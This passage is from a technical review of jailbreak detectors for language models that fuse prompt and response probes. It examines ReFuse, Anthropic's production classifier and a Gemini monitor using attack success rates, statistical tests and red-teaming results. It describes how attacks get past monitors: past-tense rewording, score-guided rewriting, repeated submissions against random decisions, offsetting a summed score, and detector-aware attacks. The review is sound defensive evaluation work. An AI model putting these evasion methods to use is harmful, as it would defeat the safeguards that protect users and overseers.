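The published percentages imply that the nine sets contain about 1,609 attempts. On LLaDA-8B-Instruct, about 60 of them succeed against the OR rule and 53 against ReFuse. Eight fewer attempts succeed against ReFuse on ReNeLLM, two fewer on PAIR and one fewer on PAD, but four more succeed on DIJA. On LLaDA-1.5, the totals are 67 for the OR rule and 64 for ReFuse.

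ReFuse has a more noticeable advantage on XSTest, where it leads to fewer refusals than the OR rule. LLaDA-8B-Instruct refuses 22 of the 180 questions with no detector, 36 with the OR rule and 28 with ReFuse. Four of the six refusals that ReFuse adds are for questions about historical events. The PastTense attack rewords harmful requests as questions about the past, so a detector that catches these requests may also reject harmless questions about history.

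The comparison is less favourable on LLaDA-1.5, where ReFuse refuses seven fewer XSTest questions than the OR rule but five more of the 180 ARC-C science questions.

The best evidence for fusing graded scores comes from Dream-7B. About 250 attack attempts succeed against the OR rule and 213 against ReFuse, and DIJA accounts for 25 of that difference of 37. ReFuse refuses only one more XSTest question and one more science question than the OR rule.

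Hazimeh and colleagues searched for a good weight and threshold for ReFuse, but they don't describe a similar search for the OR rule's two thresholds. If most harmless requests on Dream-7B score close to zero, lower thresholds might let the OR rule catch more DIJA prompts with few extra refusals. A fair test would tune both rules on the same validation data.

### How refusing more affects the comparison

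On LLaDA-8B-Instruct, ReFuse refuses six more XSTest questions and two more science questions than the prompt probe. With a threshold low enough to refuse as many questions, the prompt probe would also have caught some of the attacks it missed, but Hazimeh and colleagues do not report how many. They matched refusal rates only when comparing linear probes with larger classifiers.

A lower threshold probably can't explain the gain on DIJA. The prompt probe lets 111 DIJA attempts succeed and ReFuse lets 15, so a lower threshold would have to stop 96 more attempts while rejecting only a few more harmless questions.

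That explanation is more plausible for the other eight sets, where 68 attempts succeed against the prompt probe and 38 against ReFuse. More than half of that difference comes from ReNeLLM. ReFuse+ reduced ReNeLLM's success rate to 3.33%, but it also refused many more science questions.

### Swapping detectors between LLaDA versions

Hazimeh and colleagues swapped detectors between the two LLaDA versions in both directions.

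| Model under attack | Detector developed on | Average ASR | ReNeLLM | DIJA | Refusals, standard benchmarks | Refusals, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 3.31% | 14.44% | 8.57% | 0.74% | 15.56% |
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | LLaDA-1.5 | 4.31% | 20.00% | 12.57% | 1.30% | 17.22% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | LLaDA-1.5 | 4.00% | 17.78% | 11.43% | 1.48% | 15.56% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 2.62% | 11.67% | 6.29% | 0.93% | 17.78% |

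The detector developed on LLaDA-8B-Instruct lets fewer attacks through on both models, so its advantage seems to come from the detector itself rather than from a match between detector and model.

The two detectors differ by 1.0 percentage point on one model and 1.4 on the other. ReFuse and the OR rule differ by 0.4 and 0.2 points on the same models, so retraining the probes could change the result more than changing the rule. Training every detector several times on different samples would measure this variation. Chauhan and colleagues did something similar in their hallucination study, repeating each comparison on 25 random splits.

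The swap also doesn't show that fusion transfers better than a single view, because Hazimeh and colleagues report its results only for the fused detector. The two versions are closely related, so the swap is a mild test of transfer.

### Why in-domain AUROC hides the difference

On plainly worded requests like those in the training data, every probe and every fused detector has an AUROC above 0.98. ReFuse scores highest on LLaDA-8B-Instruct (0.9970) and LLaDA-1.5 (0.9951), but fusion has little room to improve on the single probes. On Dream-7B, the prompt probe and ReFuse tie at 0.9998, yet the DIJA attack succeeds 79.43% of the time against the prompt probe and 22.86% against ReFuse.

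With about 100 harmful and 100 benign requests, an AUROC of 0.9998 means that only about two of the 10,000 harmful-benign pairs are in the wrong order. That leaves almost no errors for a second view to correct, so a test this easy can't show whether adding one is useful.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much benchmark tests can overstate a detector's performance. Fomin trained linear probes on the hidden states of four language models, using 18 collections of malicious and benign prompts (about 105,000 in all). Fomin tested the probes first on held-out prompts from the same collections, then on whole collections left out of training.

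For Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.996 in the first test and 0.912 in the second. The gap between the two tests ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points across the four models. Many of the collections contain only malicious or only benign prompts, so a probe can score well by recognising which collection a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified the source collection with 96.6% accuracy. But the gap was still 12.5 points on collections that contain both kinds of prompt, so single-class collections can't be the whole explanation.

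### Baselines for a fair comparison

Each baseline in the table tests a different explanation for a gain from fusion. All of them should have the same false positive rate as the fused detector.

| Baseline | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Best single detector, chosen on validation data | One view would have been enough |
| OR rule with tuned thresholds | The second view helps, but graded scores do not |
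| Two detectors on the same view | Any second detector would have helped |
| One classifier on joined features | Training the detectors separately loses information |

The operator should choose both the best single detector and the fusion weight on validation data. Choosing the detector on the test set biases the comparison against fusion, and choosing the weight there biases it in favor of fusion.

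The operator equalises the false positive rates by setting every threshold on one pool of benign prompts, then checks the rates on a second pool. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) similarly compared detectors by scoring nine collections of malicious prompts against one shared benign pool, so the ranking of detectors can't change between attacks merely because the benign prompts changed. They also report how many attacks each probe catches at a false positive rate of 1%.

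The control most often missing is combining two detectors that use the same view. Cunningham and colleagues included it, and found that combining two text classifiers helped much less than combining one of them with a probe.

*Déjà VAE* (2026) studies how to detect generated images. It fuses SimLBR, an existing detector based on image content, with a score for the traces that an image generator's autoencoder leaves. To test whether any second detector would work as well, the study replaced the trace score with a second content-based detector. The original fusion did better by 6.3 points on one benchmark (interval 5.6 to 6.9) and by 3.9 points on another (interval 2.9 to 4.9).

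Even so, the trace score did not help with every generator. On images from GLIDE, performance fell from 74.9% with SimLBR alone to 62.8% with the fusion.

A stricter control is to build an ordinary ensemble first and then add the new view. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026), a study of detecting unfamiliar images, replaced its new score with each of six established detectors in turn. It also added the new score to pairs of established detectors, and detection still improved.

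Hazimeh and colleagues do not report results for a pair of probes on the same view. Such a control could combine the prompt probe with a second prompt probe that reads another layer, using the same search for a weight and threshold. It would probably not help much on DIJA, which usually gets past the prompt probe with or without masks. On PAIR and ReNeLLM, a second prompt probe might do as well as the response probe.

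Hazimeh and colleagues also don't report results for a classifier trained on joined features. *Beyond Surface Cues* (2026), which studies how to detect machine-written Korean text, argues that such a classifier would mix unlike signals and let them interfere with each other. It trains five separate detectors and combines their probabilities instead of joining its 47 features. ReFuse has so little training data that a joint classifier would need a well-tuned penalty on large weights to be a fair baseline.

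### Attack families the detector has not seen

A random split of jailbreak prompts puts prompts from the same attack method in both the training and test data, so the detector can succeed by recognising the method's template. To test whether it generalises to new attack methods, the operator has to hold out a whole attack family, train the probes and choose the fusion weight on the other families, then test on the held-out one. Repeating this for each family gives one result per family.

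ReFuse's evaluation largely meets this standard, since no jailbreaks appeared in the training or validation data. The adversarial part of WildJailbreak is a partial exception because it comes from the same collection as all the harmful training requests. None of those attacks succeed against ReFuse on any of the three models, but this result may overstate how well it would do on a new collection.

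The average over held-out sets can hide large gains and losses on individual sets. David and Fomin added short instructions after the user's prompt and read the probe at the end of them. One instruction, which told Llama-3.1-8B to read the message carefully, lowered the average AUROC by only 0.44 points. It improved detection on two collections but lowered the AUROC on a third from 83% to 63%.

The size of the gain depends on the control. Telling the model to classify the prompt raised the average AUROC by up to about four points over a probe with no added instruction. Adding any text at all can produce part of such a gain, so the classifying instructions were also compared with a neutral instruction to read carefully. They did better than this stricter baseline in 38 of 52 comparisons, but the typical gain was smaller.

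### What a probe adds to a text monitor

An operator who already has a text monitor needs to know how much a probe would add. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) compares a text monitor, a probe and a combination of both on several tasks. It cites earlier work on "black-to-white performance boosts", which also compares monitors that can access a model's internals with monitors that can't.

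One task was to recognise high-stakes inputs, and another was to predict whether a model would refuse a request. Gao set each threshold on separate data, aiming to keep the false positive rate within 5% or 10%. The table gives the true positive rates on the test data.

| Task and false positive limit | Text monitor | Probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs, 5% | 37.8% | 50.0% | 64.2% |
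| High-stakes inputs, 10% | 66.6% | 64.6% | 74.2% |
| Future refusals, 5% | 61.3% | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| Future refusals, 10% | 74.1% | 77.8% | 78.2% |

On high-stakes inputs with the 5% limit, adding the probe to the text monitor raised detection by 26 points, with a 95% interval from 15 to 43. With the 10% limit, the gain was 8 points and the interval included zero. On future refusals with the 5% limit, the combination's detection rate was 11 points higher than the text monitor's but no higher than the probe's. Because the probe alone accounts for that whole gain, comparing the combination only with the text monitor would have overstated the benefit of fusion.

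The same limit produced different false positive rates. With the 5% limit on high-stakes inputs, the text monitor flagged 0.3% of benign inputs, the probe 1.0% and the combination 0.7%. These thresholds had to be very strict because Gao had only 69 benign examples for setting them. With the 10% limit, the combination caught more than the text monitor and raised fewer false alarms, flagging 2.3% of benign inputs compared with 5.0%.

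The probe added no measurable benefit on a third task, predicting whether an AI agent would carry out malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% produced false-alarm rates of 18.7% for the probe and 20.0% for the combination. Another probe, which averaged hidden states, had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions.

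Gao also points out that the model computes its hidden states from the text, so they can't contain information that the full text lacks. A probe helps when it finds something the text monitor missed, and a better monitor might find it too. The monitor for high-stakes inputs relied on the words used, so the 26-point gain might have been smaller with a capable language model as the monitor.

The same limit applies to ReFuse, because the model computes both the prompt states and the blank response states from the prompt. McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether some dangerous states can be detected only from a model's internals.

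### A worked paired comparison

Suppose an operator tests the best single detector and a fused detector on the same 500 attack prompts, with both thresholds set to the same false positive rate. The invented results are:

| | Fused detector stops the attack | Fused detector misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Single detector stops the attack** | 430 | 10 |
| **Single detector misses it** | 28 | 32 |

The single detector misses 60 attacks, or 12.0%, and the fused detector misses 42, or 8.4%. McNemar's test uses only the 38 attacks on which the two detectors disagree, because the 430 that both stop and the 32 that both miss don't show which detector is better.

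If the detectors were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 28 to 10 is about 0.5%, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck. This is the exact form of the test. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising in language models' answers, gives an approximate form:

χ² = (|28 − 10| − 1)² / (28 + 10) = 7.6

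This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.006. Different forms of the test can disagree near the usual threshold of 0.05. In one comparison in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), an approximate form gave 0.049 and the exact form gave 0.054. The operator should therefore choose which form to use before seeing the results.

A paired bootstrap estimates the size of the improvement. The operator draws 500 prompts at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and keeps both detectors' results for each prompt together. They calculate the difference in misses, repeat this thousands of times, and take the middle 95% of the differences. Here the interval would be about 1.2 to 6.0 percentage points. If the operator treated the two sets of results as coming from different prompts, the interval would be about −0.1 to 7.3 points, which includes zero.

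These calculations assume that the prompts are independent. If the 500 prompts are 100 harmful requests in five disguises each, a detector that flags one version may flag the others too. If the differences between detectors have a correlation of 0.5 within each request, the interval widens to about −0.5 to 7.7 points.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that account for groups of related prompts, such as disguised versions of the same request. In a bootstrap, the operator can resample requests and keep all versions of each one together. This matters for ReFuse because Hazimeh and colleagues built most of their attack sets from the same HarmBench requests.

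An operator who tests nine attacks separately has nine chances of finding a difference by luck. Holm's method corrects for this by ordering the p-values and requiring the smallest to be below 0.05/9, the next below 0.05/8, and so on. *ObjexMT* (2025), a study of how well language models identify the aim of a jailbreak, applies the method to 15 comparisons and reports both McNemar's test and a bootstrap. The correction covers only the tests included in it, so it doesn't account for trying many fusion rules and reporting the best one. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) reports this limitation for its own choice among many models.

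### Prompts without a clear result

A paired test needs a result from both detectors for every prompt. Hazimeh and colleagues exclude invalid answers and those that their judge, WildGuard, could not classify, so the prompts counted may differ between defences. For example, DiffuGuard's attack success rate on the plain HarmBench requests is 1.03% on Dream-7B. With at most 180 prompts, the only fraction that rounds to 1.03% is one success in 97, so this result seems to cover little more than half of the set.

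Excluding unclear answers can also favour one detector over another. A prompt that a detector rejects always counts as a failed attack, but a prompt it lets through may produce an unclear answer and drop out of the sample. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a study of multiple-choice tests, avoids the problem by counting unscored answers as wrong. A safety evaluation could calculate its results twice, counting every unclear answer first as a successful attack and then as a failed one. If fusion does better both times, its advantage doesn't depend on the exclusions.

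### Applying the test to ReFuse

Hazimeh and colleagues report no significance tests. Their overall rates don't show how often two detectors disagree on the same prompt, but those rates do limit the possible results of a paired test.

If ReFuse and the OR rule faced the same attempts on LLaDA-8B-Instruct, the difference of seven successes between them can't be statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. In the case most favourable to finding a difference, 11 attempts succeed only against the OR rule and four succeed only against ReFuse. The exact test then gives a p-value of 0.12, and any further disagreements would raise it. Even at this low rate of disagreement, an operator would need about 3,900 independent attempts for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

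The result is similar for ReNeLLM alone. If all eight additional successes against the OR rule were one-sided disagreements, the p-value would be 0.008, just above Holm's first limit of 0.0056 for nine attacks.

By contrast, about 179 attempts succeed against the prompt probe and 53 against ReFuse. Even in the least favourable case, where no attempt succeeds against both, this split would be far too uneven to be luck. The exact p-value is unreliable, though, because attacks on the same request are not independent. A paired test also can't correct for the different refusal rates.

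### Errors in the evaluation code

Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, combined a prompt-side defence with a probe on the first few generated tokens. In November 2026, Mitra added a note saying that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results unsupported, including those for the response-time probe. The rest of the paper is unchanged, so its abstract still contains the original success rates, which should not count as evidence for combining prompt-side and response-side detection.

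Simple checks can catch errors in the scoring code before publication. A detector that never flags anything should reproduce the undefended model's results, and one that flags everything should have an attack success rate of zero and a benign refusal rate of 100%. Averaging a detector's score with a copy of itself should leave every decision unchanged.

If each detector keeps the same threshold and the prompts are the same, an OR rule can't let through more attacks than either detector alone, and it can't refuse fewer benign prompts. ReFuse's published results are consistent with this for every attack and benign test set on all three models. This check wouldn't catch an error that affects all the detectors in the same way, such as a judge that mistakes harmful answers for refusals, so someone also needs to read a sample of the answers.

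## Testing against attackers who adapt to the fused detector

Most tests of fused detectors use fixed attack prompts, but a real attacker can revise a prompt after a refusal. In ReFuse's only adaptive test, an automated rewriter with access to the fused score succeeded on 11.11% of harmful goals after nine rounds. Paid red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on Anthropic's production system and found one high-risk vulnerability. Neither test compared a fused detector with a single-view one, so they don't show whether fusion itself makes a system harder to beat.

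### Why fixed attacks overstate protection

A detector can stop nearly every prompt in a fixed test set and still miss many slightly different ones, which an attacker who gets feedback can search for. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a 2026 study of combined jailbreak defences, notes that attackers have repeatedly broken defences that looked robust against fixed attacks. All of the study's own results come from attackers who know the defence they face.

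Fixed attacks can still expose a weak detector. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) uses published jailbreaks to look for gaps that exist even before an attacker adapts. It leaves out adaptive attacks, which it treats as a stronger threat. Such a test gives strong evidence against a detector that fails it, but only weak evidence that a detector that passes offers protection.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive tests of defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads during a task. Fixed attacks rarely succeeded against the strongest defences, but automated attackers that revised their text after seeing the outcomes succeeded up to 50.0% of the time. The choice of cases may explain part of the increase, because the fixed test used 420 cases and the adaptive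 test used a vulnerable subset of 40.

Detectors that read hidden states can also fail when attackers adapt to them. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) tested HiddenDetect, which reads several layers of a model, against an attack designed with knowledge of the detector. On Llama-2-7B, 81% of the attack prompts produced a harmful answer, and 78% both produced one and evaded the detector. On Vicuna-7B, both figures were 90%. Reading several layers gave little protection because the attack targeted all of them together.

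### Whether an attacker has to satisfy two views

The main argument for fusion is that an attacker must keep two scores low while still getting a useful harmful answer. A change that lowers the prompt score might raise the response score or spoil the answer.

Research on other classifiers gives this argument some support. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) describes earlier work in which averaging linear classifiers made them harder to evade. It also describes the idea that spreading a classifier's weight evenly over its features should force an attacker to change more of them. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) applied that idea to an Android malware detector and improved its security. But the comparison with language models is loose, because rewording a prompt can change every entry of a hidden state.

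A simple calculation gives an idea of how much a second view might add. Suppose both scores depend linearly on what the attacker can change, and lowering either one by a given amount takes a change of size 1. Lowering both by that amount takes a change of size

√(2 / (1 + c))

where c is the cosine of the angle between the directions that lower the two scores. If the directions coincide, c is 1 and the second view adds nothing. If they are unrelated, c is 0 and the attacker needs a change 1.41 times as large. The required change doubles at c = −0.5 and grows without limit as c approaches −1, where anything that lowers one score raises the other.

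Two views can complement each other on fixed attacks without making evasion much harder for an attacker who adapts. Fusion resists such an attacker only if it is hard to lower both scores at once.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) gives a more general condition for several monitors. An attacker who makes small changes can't improve the attack undetected if every change that would help it also pushes at least one monitor past its threshold. The condition does not cover larger changes, such as a completely rewritten prompt.

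The same paper considers K independent monitors under an OR rule. If each detects an attack with probability p, together they detect it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 60%, the detection rate is 84% with two monitors and 94% with three. However, the paper reports saturation in its experiments with up to three monitors, and it does not claim that attackers need more effort as monitors are added.

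The argument is strongest when one view reads something that attackers can't disguise without losing part of what they want. A harmful answer is useful only if the attacker can recover the information in it, and Anthropic's tests with science questions showed that disguising an answer can make it less accurate. ReFuse's response probe has less of this advantage because it reads only blank positions.

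The argument fails when one change lowers both scores. ReNeLLM does this in most attempts on Dream-7B, even though its developers did not design it to evade ReFuse's probes.

Attackers also have an easier task if they can see the fused score, because they can tell from one number whether a revision helped, without knowing which view caused the rejection. In a cascade, the attacker may need to get past only the first view.

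An attacker who lowers only one score may make the views disagree enough to raise suspicion. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) describes earlier work that used disagreement within a diverse ensemble to identify evasion attempts. An operator could review requests whose prompt and response scores differ widely, but this would miss attacks that lower both scores.

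### Adding scores or using an OR rule

The choice of fusion rule affects which scores an attacker has to lower. The example below assumes two independent, normally distributed scores, measured in standard deviations above their benign means. The sum rule rejects a request if the scores total at least 4.37, and the OR rule rejects it if either score reaches 3.29. Both rules have a false positive rate of 0.1%.

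| The attack's two scores | Sum | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | Reject | Reject |
| 3 and 3 | Reject | Accept |
| 4 and 0 | Accept | Reject |
| 6 and −2 | Accept | Reject |

If the detector sums the two scores, an attacker who can push one very low can leave the other high and still evade detection. The OR rule prevents this by rejecting any input with either score above its threshold, but it accepts inputs with two moderately high scores that the sum would reject. It also needs higher thresholds to avoid extra false alarms.

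ReFuse's sigmoid scores limit this offset, but Anthropic's logits do not. With the production weights, a classifier logit of −4.9 cancels a probe logit of 4.

An operator could use the sum and also reject any request with a single score above 3.9. In this example, the extra check would stop the last two attacks in the table and add at most 0.01 percentage points to the false positive rate. It would not stop an attacker who can lower both scores to moderate levels.

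### ReFuse's adaptive test

In the PAIR attack, a language model repeatedly rewrites a harmful request. Hazimeh and colleagues modified PAIR to give the rewriter ReFuse's fused score as feedback. They counted a goal as achieved if at least one rewritten version passed the detector and got a harmful answer. The share of goals achieved rose with the number of rounds and reached 11.11% after nine.

This figure can't be compared directly with ReFuse's 0.56% attack success rate on fixed PAIR prompts, because the fixed test measures the share of prompts that succeed, while the adaptive test measures the share of goals for which at least one of several attempts succeeds. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many conclusions drawn from attack success rates rest on comparing unlike quantities in this way.

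Repetition alone can produce a large difference. If each attempt had an independent 0.56% chance of success, 21 attempts per goal would achieve 11.1% of goals, even if the rewriter learned nothing from the score. Real attempts are not independent, and some goals are easier than others, so this calculation does not explain the result. But it does show that the increase from 0.56% to 11.11% does not measure how much the score helped the attacker.

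Giving the rewriter the same number of attempts without the score would separate the effect of feedback from the effect of repetition. Giving it the same number of attempts against each probe alone and against the OR rule would test whether fusion helped. Hazimeh and colleagues report neither comparison.

Hazimeh and colleagues' rewriter had more information than an ordinary user, who would see an answer or a fixed refusal but no score, and less than an attacker with access to the model and both probes. They name as a limitation that they did not test attacks that use gradients, which measure how small changes to the input affect each score. This omission is important because HiddenDetect failed almost completely against a detector-aware attack, although ReFuse might not fail to the same extent.

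### Feedback and repetition in the Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues measured the effect of repetition in their study of requests for help with cyberattacks. An attacker model had ten turns to rewrite each of 100 requests. After each turn, it learned whether the attempt had passed the monitor and whether the answer was harmful. The researchers ran the procedure 20 times per request, then calculated how often the attacker would have succeeded by repeating its first turn independently:

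1 − (1 − M/N)^T

Here M is the number of successes among N first turns, and T is the number of repetitions. If two of 20 first turns succeed, ten repetitions have a 65% chance of at least one success. Across the 100 requests, repeating the first turn worked better than revising it, whatever the number of turns. When the attacker had examples from other runs, revising worked better, but only by a negligible margin.

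Feedback might have helped more if the attacker had received a graded score, as ReFuse's rewriter did. An automated search for better general instructions did help, raising the attacker's single-turn success rate from 20% to 26%.

Because revision had not helped, Kramár and colleagues used single rewrites for their main results. These are the attacks rewritten as stories, which the probe missed about twice as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. The prompts in this data set do not adapt to the detector, although it is still called "Adaptive Red Teaming". The paper gives no separate figure for the cascade, so the results don't show how well the two detectors together resist such attacks. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

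They also warn that random decisions can help an attacker who tries repeatedly. If a detector randomly accepts a borderline request one time in ten, an attacker who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of getting it through at least once. A fixed threshold would give an identical prompt the same decision every time.

### Red-teaming Anthropic's production system

Paid red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's production system, over an estimated 1,736 hours. The test was adaptive because they could revise their strategies after seeing the model's responses. Cunningham and colleagues report one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. None of the red-teamers found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that worked on all eight target questions.

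The discovery rate was 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, the lowest of Anthropic's four systems. But because only one vulnerability was found, the 95% interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028, which includes the measured rates of the other three. If the production system and the earlier cascade had the same underlying rate, a result at least this favourable to the production system would occur about half the time.

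Failing to find a universal jailbreak also doesn't prove that none exists. Paid red-teamers didn't find one in the earlier cascade, but experts outside the bounty programme later did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

The campaign tested the complete system, including the guarded model, the probe that selects exchanges for further checking, the text classifier and the fused score. The production system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the earlier cascade guarded Claude Opus 4 and used a different first stage. Before testing these two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks, so comparisons with the two oldest systems are less direct.

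To isolate the effect of fusion, red-teamers would also have to attack a version that uses the same probe in its first stage but only the classifier's score in its second. Both versions would need the same guarded model, questions, rewards and false positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues report no such test. They compared fused and single detectors only on a fixed collection of exchanges, where attackers could not adapt to the change in detector.

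If the two versions had the high-risk vulnerability rates measured for the earlier cascade and the production system, red-teamers would need to make about eight million attempts on each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Counting partial successes, such as the number of target questions answered, could require fewer attempts.

The complete system still needs testing because attackers can exploit faults outside the detectors. Cunningham and colleagues found during development and red-teaming that infrastructure bugs could create effective jailbreaks, which better classifiers alone would not fix.
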